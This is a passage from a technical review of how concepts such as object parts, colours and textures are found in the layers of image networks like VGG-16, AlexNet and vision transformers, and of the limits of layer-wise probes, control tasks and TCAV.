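The two methods agree more in later layers. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi checked whether filters that did well on their own also received large positive weights. The correlation was statistically significant for 47 per cent of concepts at conv1, 69 per cent at conv2 and around 80 per cent from conv3 onwards. Counting single filters therefore misrepresents early layers most.

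Counting detectors also misrepresents networks trained without labels. Their fifth layers have few object detectors, but much of their information about objects is spread over several filters, so the count misses it. Combining filters raised these networks' outlining scores five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained on labelled images.

The methods could lead to opposite conclusions about colour in late layers. A weighted sum of filters keeps improving as filters are added, up to 128, so a good deal of colour information must remain. Counting colour filters might suggest that the network has discarded colour, because there are few at conv5.

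One weakness of combinations, which matters for parts, is that the weights for two concepts can be so similar that the probe barely separates them. Fong and Vedaldi measured this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. At conv5, the cosine between the outlining weights was 0.86 for "wheel" and "bicycle", and 0.72 for both "dog" and "ear" and "dog" and "tail".

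A probe for wheels at that layer is therefore largely a probe for bicycles. Since the scoring uses only images that contain a wheel, marking the whole bicycle earns partial credit. If a bicycle covers 20,000 pixels and its wheels cover 8,000 of them, a probe that marks the whole bicycle gets an IoU of 0.40. Some of the rise in part scores towards the last layers may come from better detection of the objects that the parts belong to. A fairer test would measure whether the probe can distinguish the wheels from the frame of the same bicycle.

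When the task was only to decide whether a concept was present, the nearest neighbours of "wheel" were "headlight", at 0.66, and "car", at 0.53. Anything that usually appears in photographs with a wheel is useful evidence for that task.

### What human raters see in early and late layers

Both methods depend on a fixed vocabulary and on overlap with an outline. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used neither in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*. They started with 4.7 million human choices from a task in which people see photographs of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and pick the odd one out. They simulated the same task for VGG-16 by pairing the two images to which the network responded most similarly and treating the third as the odd one out.

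A statistical model then learned a small set of properties, called dimensions, that predicted the choices. Each image has a value of zero or more on each dimension, and most values are close to zero. The model needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16's penultimate layer, the second of its three fully connected layers. Two experts looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension and rated the dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. They didn't know which dimensions came from people. They agreed on about 82 per cent of the ratings, and a third rater settled the rest.

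The raters found 5 of the 68 human dimensions and 6 of the 70 network dimensions unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated in VGG-16. Some dimensions that looked semantic were only roughly so. One seemed to represent animals, but had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh.

Mahner and colleagues repeated the procedure for convolutional blocks 1, 3 and 5, after averaging each feature map over the image. The visual bias was strongest in the early layers, and the fraction of semantic dimensions was largest in the penultimate layer. Object similarities in that layer also matched human judgements best, with a correlation of 0.55. The shift from visual to semantic dimensions therefore doesn't depend on IoU, since averaging removes all information about location.

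Semantic information also keeps increasing after the convolutional layers, so conv5_3 is only the last layer with a spatial grid for locating it, not its peak. The rated images showed whole objects, so we can't tell from the ratings where parts peak. A "semantic" rating also differs from an "object" label in Broden. A filter for oranges could match an object label perfectly by responding to round orange things, but a rater might well call that response visual.

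A different comparison with people puts parts earlier. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* starts from the finding that people take longer to spot a broken object among intact copies if the break falls at a natural boundary between parts. An object cut in a natural place apparently looks more like the whole. To test VGG-16 for the same effect, the study measured how far each layer's response to a broken object lies from its response to the intact one. With *d*ₙ for a natural cut and *d*ᵤ for an unnatural one, the index is

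(*d*ᵤ − *d*ₙ) / (*d*ᵤ + *d*ₙ)

If the distances are 3 for the unnatural cut and 2 for the natural one, the index is 0.2. A positive index means the layer resembles people in this respect. The index became positive in the intermediate layers of VGG-16 but turned negative from about the fourth or fifth block onwards, where part detectors start to do well.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A detector needs only a few filters that respond to a part. The index depends on the distance between complete responses, so every filter affects it. By the fifth block, VGG-16 may contain good detectors for wheels and heads while most of its filters respond to things that have little to do with the boundaries between parts.

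## Is it size or complexity that pushes a concept deeper?

Deeper layers of a convolutional network have larger receptive fields and come after more processing steps, so a concept that is easiest to find in a late layer might need the larger field or the extra processing. Experiments that partly separate the two suggest that both matter. A layer's receptive field has to cover enough of the image to recognise a concept, but many concepts also seem to need more processing than an early layer provides, even if its receptive field is large.

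*Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) warned that higher layers may capture some simple patterns because those patterns are larger in the input, not because they are more complex.

### What each explanation predicts

If size alone determines the best layer for a part, that layer is the one whose receptive field matches the part's width. VGG-16's receptive fields roughly double from one pooling stage to the next (44, 100 and 212 pixels at pool3, pool4 and pool5), so enlarging the image by a factor *s* should move the best layer about log₂ *s* stages deeper. For example, a 100-pixel part that matches pool4 should match pool5 when the image is doubled in size and pool3 when it is halved. Effective receptive fields also roughly double at each stage, so they predict the same shift.

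If only complexity matters, the best layer for a part depends on how many steps it takes to distinguish that part from other things. A filter that gives a positive sum for a dark disc on a light background gives a negative sum for a light disc on a dark background, because reversing the contrast flips all the signs. To respond to both, a network needs one filter for each and a second layer that adds their positive responses. The concept "disc" therefore takes two steps at any size, so enlarging the image shouldn't change which layer matches it best.

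Both explanations could also be right. A concept would then first appear in the earliest layer that is deep enough and has a wide enough receptive field. Suppose that recognising an eye takes at least seven convolutions and a receptive field as wide as the eye. In VGG-16, a 20-pixel eye would first appear at the seventh convolution, even though the fifth already covers 24 pixels. Doubling the eye to 40 pixels wouldn't change the layer, because the seventh convolution covers 40 pixels. Doubling it again to 80 would move it to the tenth, which covers 92. So an experiment that enlarges a small part and finds no shift doesn't rule out an effect of size.

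The direct test would be to run the same frozen VGG-16 on the same photographs at two sizes and see which layer detects each part best. None of the studies discussed here did this. Wang and colleagues varied the size of the vehicles, but only with detectors from pool4. The results of the direct test would still be hard to interpret, because a frozen network has learned its filters from objects at the sizes common in its training photographs. Pool5 might have no filter for a 200-pixel wheel even if its receptive field were the right size.

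Neuroscientists face the same problem when they match layers to areas of the brain. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* found that conv3_1 of VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, best predicted neurons in the first visual area of monkeys. At the image size used, the receptive field of conv3_1 spanned about 0.68 degrees of the visual field, roughly the same as the neurons' receptive fields. But with smaller input images, each pixel would have covered more of the visual field, and an earlier layer would have matched the neurons in size. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* therefore uses the data to choose both the image size and the layer.

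### Training the same network on larger and smaller images

Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of the rescaling prediction in *Size Matters*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the photographs by different amounts, which changes their size in pixels without adding detail. They then fitted a probe to each layer to predict the class of the image, to see which layers improved on the one before. These are the results for ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers.

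| Image size | Accuracy of the network | Where the probes improve |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 84.64% | Mainly in the first two thirds of the layers |
| 224 × 224 | 92.79% | Most evenly across the layers |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 86.77% | Mainly in the second half |

As the images are enlarged, the network's processing shifts to deeper layers, as the size explanation predicts. Complexity alone can't explain this shift, because the photographs show the same things at every size.

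The size of the object matters, rather than the size of the whole image. Richter and colleagues placed the original 32-pixel photographs at random positions on a black canvas of 160 × 160 pixels, and the probe results were much the same as without the canvas. When the photographs were 160 pixels wide, the improvement was spread very differently across the layers.

In networks without skip connections, such as VGG-16, the receptive field also indicates where the improvement stops. Richter and colleagues define the border layer as the first layer whose input comes from a layer with a receptive field larger than the image. For 32-pixel images, the seventh convolution of VGG-16 is the first to exceed the image, with a receptive field of 40 pixels, so the border layer is the eighth. From there on, the probes did about as well as the whole network, and the last six convolutions added almost nothing.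 On 224-pixel images, even the last convolution covers only 196 pixels, so VGG-16 has no border layer.

A second experiment changed the receptive field but kept the number of layers the same. Richter and colleagues trained a version of VGG-19 with *dilated* filters, whose nine weights are spread over a 5 × 5 area instead of a 3 × 3 one, so each convolution widens the receptive field by twice as much. By the usual recursion, this moves the border layer for 32-pixel images from the eighth convolution to the sixth. The useful layers again ended at the border layer, after fewer processing steps than in the ordinary VGG-19.

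These results are limited evidence about parts for two reasons. The probes predicted the class of the image, and ten classes may take fewer steps to separate than a hundred kinds of part. Richter and colleagues also retrained the networks for every image size, so the experiments show which layers a network learns to use for classification when it can adapt to the size of the objects, but not whether the best layer for a wheel would move from pool4 to pool5 in a VGG-16 with fixed weights.

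Further processing can still help once a layer covers the whole image, even though the last layers of VGG-16 are idle. In ResNet-18, which has skip connections, probes kept improving well past the border layer. Removing the connections lowered the network's accuracy on 32-pixel images from 84.61 to 79.05 per cent. Richter and colleagues suggest that skip connections preserve features with small receptive fields, which later layers can then process. The last layers of VGG-16 may be idle partly because they have lost those features.

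### Similar receptive fields at different depths

Another way to separate size from depth is to compare two networks whose receptive fields grow at different rates. In the part-detector comparison described earlier, a VGG-16 layer after ten convolutions had a receptive field of 92 pixels, an AlexNet layer after three had one of 99 pixels, and the two had nearly the same mAP.

Textures show a similar pattern. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* compared network layers with neurons in V2, the brain's second visual area, which respond differently to natural textures than to simpler patterns. AlexNet's second layer resembled these neurons, but its first did not. In VGG-16, the match improved most between the second and third layers. The error of the best match fell from 0.42 to 0.15 with one fitting method, and by similar proportions with two others.

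If the five VGG layers in that study are the five blocks, the third comes after seven convolutions, while AlexNet's second comes after only two. Their receptive fields are much closer in size, at 40 pixels for VGG and 51 for AlexNet before pooling. The layers that failed had receptive fields of 14 pixels in VGG and 11 in AlexNet. This fits the size explanation, especially for textures, since a layer has to cover several repeats of a pattern to recognise it as a texture. The comparison is still loose, because the two networks also differ in the size and number of their filters.

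### Body parts of near and distant people

Photographs of people at different distances can be used to test this without changing a network's weights. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) fitted probes for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes to three trained networks. AlexNet and VGG-16 were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, while Mask R-CNN is a larger network that finds and outlines objects. In AlexNet and VGG-16, she tested the last convolution before each pooling step except the first.

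The probes are weighted sums of filters, as in Net2Vec, but Schwalbe changed the method for learning the weights. The original method gave average IoU scores below 0.05 for parts, which a probe could match by marking every pixel. Her version optimises the overlap with the labelled region more directly. It also omits the thresholds on the filters, a change that made no noticeable difference to the scores.

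Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from labelled joints, then grouped people so that heights within a group differ by less than a factor of two. The last column of this table is based on a leg length of 0.3 times the person's height, the same ratio she used to choose the size of some of her probes.

| Group | Height as a share of the image | Height in a 224-pixel image | Length of a leg |
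|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20 to 0.38 | 45 to 85 pixels | 13 to 26 pixels |
| Middle | 0.38 to 0.71 | 85 to 159 pixels | 26 to 48 pixels |
| Close | 0.71 to 1.33 | 159 to 298 pixels | 48 to 89 pixels |

People in the close group appear about 3.5 times as tall as people in the far group. If size pushes a concept deeper, the best layer for a leg should be almost two pooling stages deeper for close people than for distant ones.

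Schwalbe found little sign of such a difference. Later layers generally gave the best results, and the scores for the three groups differed by no more than she expected, given that the IoU rule penalises small regions more heavily. Training a probe on only one group could even lower its score on that group. If a layer represented near and distant legs differently, a probe trained on only one of them should have scored better on it.

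She concludes that the representation of body parts is mostly size invariant, but her comparison of the probes' weights supports a weaker claim. In the best layers, the weights learned from one size group had a cosine of more than 0.7 with the weights learned from all sizes. But the weights for all sizes partly combine those for the three groups, which raises the cosine. If they were a plain average of three weight vectors of equal magnitude, a cosine of 0.7 with each would require a cosine of only about 0.24 between any two of them. The probes for different sizes could therefore share some filters and still differ a lot.

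Another part of the study tests complexity more directly. Schwalbe gave some probes for AlexNet and VGG-16 a wider view by letting them add up responses from an area as large as the body part instead of from one position. At the top of VGG-16's third block, where positions are 4 pixels apart, an area 65 pixels tall spans about 16 positions. The probe can then use a region about 100 pixels tall instead of 40, which is slightly more than a single position covers at the top of the fourth block. This gives it the wider view of a later layer without the three extra convolutions.

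The wider probes improved some scores, but the best layer rarely changed. If early layers did worse only because they cover too little of the image, wider probes should have let them match the later layers. The extra convolutions must therefore contribute something that a larger area alone doesn't.

The results for hands and feet were weak in AlexNet and VGG-16. Schwalbe suggests the labels and the scoring rule as possible reasons. She marked a hand as a dot at the wrist and a foot as a dot at the ankle, each with a diameter of 2.5% of the person's height. For someone 218 pixels tall, the dot is about 5 pixels across, while positions in the last convolution are 16 pixels apart. A probe that marked one 16 × 16 cell around a 5 × 5 dot would have an IoU of only 0.10.

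But eyes had dots of the same size, and Schwalbe doesn't list them among the weak results, so small labels can't be the whole explanation. The dot for an eye lies on the eye, whereas the dot for a hand lies beside it. Hands also vary in shape between photographs much more than eyes do, and may take more processing to recognise. The larger Mask R-CNN did much better overall than the other two networks, which is consistent with hands needing more processing, but it was also trained on photographs in which people were labelled, and it worked on larger images.

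*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) offers a possible reason why a layer can respond to the same part at several sizes. It reports that the middle blocks of ResNet-18 contain many filters that respond to a pattern at different scales. Switching these filters off disproportionately harmed object recognition when the objects changed size. The paper describes its evidence as tentative and attributes the effect to skip connections, which VGG-16 and AlexNet don't have.

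### Do segments grow because the receptive field does?

Another way to study size is to use the network's responses to divide the image into segments, without any labels, and measure the segments at each layer. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) did this for several convolutional networks and transformers, including the vision transformers MViT and ViT-b. Its supplement lists the average segment size, as a percentage of the image, at four layers of each network.

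| Layer examined | Receptive field in VGG-16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | MViT | ViT-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 32 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 80 | 15.5 | 23.9 | 28.1 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 176 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 54.1 |

The VGG-16 layers examined are the last convolutions of blocks 2 to 5. The usual recursion gives them receptive fields of 14, 40, 92 and 196 pixels. These are slightly larger than the published values but follow the same pattern.

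In these figures, segments are larger at deeper layers, even in transformers, where every layer can draw on the whole image. Most of this growth follows from the method rather than from deeper layers picking out larger things. Kowal and colleagues start at the deepest layer and group its positions into segments with similar responses. They then divide each segment further at the layer before it, and so on. A segment at an earlier layer is always a piece of a segment from the next deeper layer, so it can never be larger.

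You can estimate how much segments would grow with depth from the splitting alone. If the method divided the image into two equal segments at the deepest layer and halved every segment at each earlier layer, the average sizes from layer 1 to layer 4 would be 6.25, 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent of the image. MViT's averages are 7.5, 15.2, 28.1 and 50.1 per cent. Even a network with random weights would give smaller segments at earlier layers, as long as the method kept dividing them.

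Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that the match between segment size and receptive field is "expected by design", and use it to check that their segments suit each layer. They compare their segments with those from an older method, which divides the image by colour regardless of the layer. The older method's segments stay between 2.2 and 2.8 per cent of the image at all four layers of VGG-16, so the photographs themselves don't explain the growth in segment size across layers. But the older method doesn't cut segments out of larger ones, as the newer one does, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the growth comes from the cutting. Dividing each layer's responses independently would be a better test.

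Differences between the networks are more informative than the growth within each one, because all the networks went through the same procedure. At the first layer examined, segments in ViT-b are almost three times as large as those in VGG-16. Kowal and colleagues also found both small patches and whole images among the last-layer concepts of a ViT-b, whereas late concepts in convolutional networks tended to cover the entire foreground or background. A wide receptive field therefore seems to allow large concepts in early layers, and small concepts can still occur in late ones.

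### Networks that can use the whole image from the first layer

Transformers can still help to separate size from complexity if the method doesn't impose an order on the layers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled individual units in four vision transformers, each with 12 blocks and 768 units per block. The models share an architecture, but one was trained on labelled images, two on unlabelled images, and one on images with captions.

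Dorszewski and colleagues found the images that most strongly activated each unit, then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a word fits an image, to pick the best label from 20,000 common English words. They kept only the units with above-average scores, a little over 300 per block, and sorted their labels into categories such as colours, textures and materials, and objects and machines.

Unit labels changed with depth in much the same way in all four transformers. Colours were the main category in the first block and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels roughly doubled from the early to the late blocks, partly because early units often shared a label. For example, 19 units in the first block of the transformer trained on labelled images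 were labelled "green". The sequence in ResNet-50 was very similar, even though its receptive field grows with depth and that of the transformers doesn't.

This is good evidence that objects appear late partly because they take many steps to compute. Dorszewski and colleagues also suggest that complex concepts might need the nonlinearities that come with depth. The theoretical receptive field can't explain this order. The size of what the early units respond to can't explain it either, because a photograph that is almost entirely green contains a very large green region.

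The effective receptive field of a transformer may still grow with depth. In one comparison, Kowal and colleagues allowed for this by using the average distance over which ViT-b combines information instead of its theoretical receptive field. Dorszewski and colleagues didn't measure that distance, so their results don't fully separate size from complexity.

Their categories also do not include parts. CLIP compares words with whole images, so a unit that responds to dogs' ears might well get the label "dog". *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes some transformer features that respond to parts. In the first two layers, it found features for noisy, repetitive textures and for water-like backgrounds with birds in front of them. Later layers had features for curtains, mosquito nets and grass, and still later ones had features for human fingers, dog ears and odometers. In these examples, the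 early features cover broad stretches of background and the late ones cover small parts, which is the opposite of what size alone would predict. However, these are only a few selected examples, not a count.

### Deep networks that cover only small patches

The opposite test is to keep a network deep but stop its receptive field from growing. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such networks, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet is almost the same as ResNet-50, but it uses 1 × 1 filters in place of most of the 3 × 3 filters. A 1 × 1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position, so it adds a processing step without widening the receptive field.

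Each position in a BagNet's last convolutional layer covers a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The network scores every class from each patch alone and averages the scores over the image. It ignores how the patches are arranged, so an image of five separate wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

The table gives the top-5 accuracy of the three versions on ImageNet, meaning the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses. The figure for 9 pixels comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021). The last column gives the correlation between each BagNet's class scores and VGG-16's.

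| Patch | Top-5 accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| 17 × 17 | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33 × 33 | 87.6% | 0.88 |

A BagNet using patches 17 pixels wide classifies photographs about as well as AlexNet. AlexNet's first layer has a receptive field 11 pixels wide and responds mostly to colours and textures. A small receptive field therefore doesn't limit a layer to such simple concepts if enough processing comes before it. Patch size also matters, since the error rate falls by about a third each time the patch width roughly doubles (from 30.0 to 19.5 to 12.4 per cent), although the number of layers stays almost the same.

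It is less clear how much of the BagNets' success comes from depth. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* reports that a much shallower classifier, with one hidden layer on top of fixed patch features, was competitive with a BagNet of similar patch size. But its 6-pixel patches came from images only 64 pixels wide, so each spanned 9 per cent of the image's width, compared with 4 per cent for a 9-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. Each patch therefore covered more of an object, which may have made up for the classifier's lack of depth.

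The patches that count most towards a class often show object parts or pieces of them. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and typewriters by their keys, and for many animals the eyes and legs matter. BagNets identify the tench, a fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. People can name most of these features, which fit inside a patch 33 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

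VGG-16 also seems to depend heavily on small regions, despite its much larger receptive field. Brendel and Bethge covered patches of a photograph one at a time and then all together, and compared the changes in the class score. If a network scores each patch independently, the individual changes should add up to the combined change. For VGG-16, they nearly did when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but the match was weaker for deeper networks. In another test, an algorithm scrambled the photographs, preserving local textures but not overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise.

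The late layers of VGG-16 may succeed largely because they process small regions better, rather than because they can use larger ones. That would help explain why pool5 can detect small parts. It doesn't explain why part detectors from the top of block 3, which have a 40-pixel receptive field, scored so much lower than those from block 5, since a BagNet does well with an even smaller one. The reason may be that the top of block 3 comes after only seven convolutions. But small patches are also easier to use for classifying a photograph than for detecting parts, because a BagNet can average evidence from across the image, while a part detector has to be right about each location. Fitting part detectors to a 33-pixel BagNet would help settle this. If they did much better than those from block 3, block 3's low score would be due to too little processing rather than too small a receptive field.

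## What can a layer-by-layer probe not show?

Which layer scores best depends on the labels, the scoring rule and the detector. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. Experimenters can check for most of these problems, but the comparisons of AlexNet and VGG-16 described so far include only some of the checks.

### One detector, two labels

Suppose a photograph shows a wheel 96 pixels across, with a hub 32 pixels across at its centre. A detector built from pool3 marks a disc 40 pixels wide around the same centre, and one built from pool4 marks a disc 80 pixels wide. The IoU of two discs with the same centre is the smaller diameter squared divided by the larger diameter squared.

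| Label | Pool3 detector | Pool4 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Wheel hub | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The best-matching layer in a probe depends on how finely the annotators labelled parts. If they label hubs instead of wheels, the best match changes from pool4 to pool3, even though each layer's detector still marks the same pixels. The best remedy is to score every layer against several levels of a part hierarchy, such as the one in ADE20K, and see whether the best-matching layer changes. This works only for annotated levels.

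A label can also be coarser than what the network has learned. Most probes learn one list of weights per concept from all the training images. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted a separate list to each image and compared the lists. They found that a single concept often splits into groups, such as nearby and distant cars, and that the lists for cars, buses and trucks partly overlap. An ordinary probe averages out the smaller groups, even with only 50 to 100 training images. If nearby cars were easiest to detect at one layer and distant cars at another, the scores for "car" would not show either peak.

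Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, found that classes were less divided in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, where most images of a class fell into one cluster. Both results could be right, because training pushes the last layers to produce the same output for all images of a class.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the choice of counterexamples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained probes to find clinical features of skin lesions in a ResNet-50. The probes were 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random images as counterexamples, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate with lesions that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

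### How well can a coarse grid outline a small part?

A detector that marks whole grid cells can't follow the edges of a part, which limits the IoU it can reach. Suppose the part is a 20 × 20 pixel square, each cell is as wide as the stride, and the detector always marks the best possible set of cells.

| Stride | VGG-16 layers | Highest IoU, best alignment | Highest IoU, worst alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
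| 16 | pool4, conv5_3 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 32 | pool5 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

At stride 16, the best case is a cell that lies wholly inside the part, which gives 256 / 400. The worst case is a part centred on the corner where four cells meet. The detector then does best by marking all four, which gives 400 / 1,024. At stride 32, the best case is a part that fits inside one cell (400 / 1,024). In the worst case, the detector must again mark four cells to do best (400 / 4,096).

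A pool5 detector of this kind could not reach an IoU of 0.4 on a 20-pixel part, even if it recognised every example. An IoU of 0.35 would be close to the best possible score at pool5, but mediocre for a well-aligned part at pool4.

Some methods are less limited by the size of a grid cell. Network Dissection interpolates between grid positions before it applies the threshold, so the marked region can be smaller than a cell. Fong and Vedaldi apply the threshold first, so every response that passes marks a region of the same size, regardless of its strength. Learning the size of the box, or checking only whether the peak lies on the part, avoids most of the problem.

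### Do some layers get a more powerful probe?

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a frozen network to predict the class of the image. If *h* is the list of a layer's responses, the probe computes

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The weights *W* and offsets *b* give each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

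A later layer can't contain information about the image that was missing from the layer feeding it. Yet the probes' error in ResNet-50 fell from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the last. Probes therefore measure how easily a linear classifier can extract information, not how much information a layer contains. If a probe can't detect wheels at pool2, that layer may still contain the information in a form the probe can't use.

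The probes also received more input features in later layers. Alain and Bengio averaged each feature map of ResNet-50 over the image, which left one number per filter, and the number of filters doubles from stage to stage.

| Numbers available to each probe | Error after the stage's first block | Error after its last block |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
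| 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Of the 63 points of improvement, 53 occur within a stage, where the number of filters stays constant, so the extra filters can't explain most of the trend. They may have contributed to the 10-point drop between the last two stages.

A probe can use a layer's activations with or without averaging them over the image, and this choice can reverse which layer has the advantage. With averaging, VGG-16 provides 256 inputs at pool3 and 512 each at pool4 and pool5. Without averaging, it provides 200,704 at pool3, 100,352 at pool4 and 25,088 at pool5. A probe with more inputs than training images can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new images is informative.

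For the network Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen responses. Some layers had about 4,000 responses and others up to 426,320, so the share used varied widely between layers. They acknowledge finding no simple "fair" solution.

Good probe accuracy alone doesn't show that a layer has learned anything. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers before any training. It is therefore also useful to probe an untrained copy of the network.

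### Testing a probe on random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always get tag 17. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

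They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe, the results in per cent were:

| ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but clearly more selective on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps the probe guess their part of speech. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

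Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word such as "love" the same random tag, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used representations from an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, which makes it harder to compare layers with.

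Researchers have used random labels to check probes of models that process both images and text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffled the labels for tasks such as recognising objects and dog breeds, and the probes did poorly, as intended. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 examples, and the probes stayed at chance in every layer of three models. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), probes that predicted the answer to a question about an image beat the random-label control by more than 25 percentage points at one position in the model and by less than 10 at another.

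These controls are weaker than Hewitt and Liang's original, at least where each example gets its own random label. Hewitt and Liang's test sentences consist mostly of words that the probe has already seen, so memorising the labels helps. But no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels for new images better than chance, so a result at chance doesn't show that the probe is too weak to memorise. It can rule out some errors, such as test images leaking into the training set.

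A closer equivalent would assign a random label to each object class, for example by putting half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in group A and half in group B, and test the probe on new photographs of the same classes. If a pool5 probe could learn these groups as easily as it learns "contains a wheel", it might be detecting wheels by recognising the kinds of object that have them. None of the AlexNet and VGG-16 comparisons described earlier included this control.

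### Did the probe find the wheel or the car?

A detector that fires in the right place may still be responding to the part's surroundings, and receptive fields in deeper layers include more of them. A square around a 97-pixel wheel fills 94 per cent of pool4's receptive field but only 21 per cent of pool5's. For a 37-pixel headlight, the figures are 14 and 3 per cent. Comparing areas overstates the influence of the surroundings, because pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect the response more.

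Two altered copies of each photograph can show whether a wheel detector relies on context. In the first, the experimenter covers the wheel with a square of random pixels and leaves the rest of the car visible. If the detector still fires at the square, it must be using the surroundings. In the second, the experimenter keeps the wheel and replaces everything else. If the detector stops firing, it needs the surroundings, even if it also uses the wheel. If pool5 beat pool4 on the original photographs but not on the second set of copies, its advantage would come from context.

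The cover used in the test should not be round, because its outline could suggest a wheel. The wheel must also stay the same size, because cropping and enlarging it would change which layers have receptive fields large enough to contain it. A patch of random pixels is unlike anything in the training photographs, so a detector might stop firing just because the image is strange.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids unnatural patches by using pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. A feature that represents striped bellies should activate only for the striped image, whereas one that relies on the background should respond equally to both. Pairs of cars with and without headlights would allow the same test for parts at each layer.

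### Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can detect a concept that the network barely needs, such as colour. Fong and Vedaldi could still detect colours in AlexNet's fifth layer by combining many filters. But when Gu and Tresp converted ImageNet photographs to grey, the accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-16 did not drop significantly, and retraining on grey images recovered the lost accuracy.

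Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a test of whether a class score is sensitive to a concept. They collect random images and images that show the concept, such as stripes, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets using one layer's responses. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) **v** is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept.

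They then ask what would happen to the score for a class, such as "zebra", if the layer's responses moved slightly in that direction. For an image *x*, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · **v**

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of the layer's responses, *h* is the function by which the rest of the network computes the class score from them, and ∇*h* lists how quickly the score changes with each response. If the layer had only two responses, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) would give 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

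The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of images of the class for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

If 80 out of 100 zebra images have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. The size of each positive sensitivity doesn't affect the score, so 0.001 counts as much as 10.

Random images also produce a concept activation vector (CAV), so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from 0.5. For image classifiers, this control is more useful than random labels tested on new images because it checks whether the result is stable. Kim and colleagues applied their method, TCAV, to GoogLeNet and Inception v3 and found the expected links between stripes and zebras and between red and fire engines.

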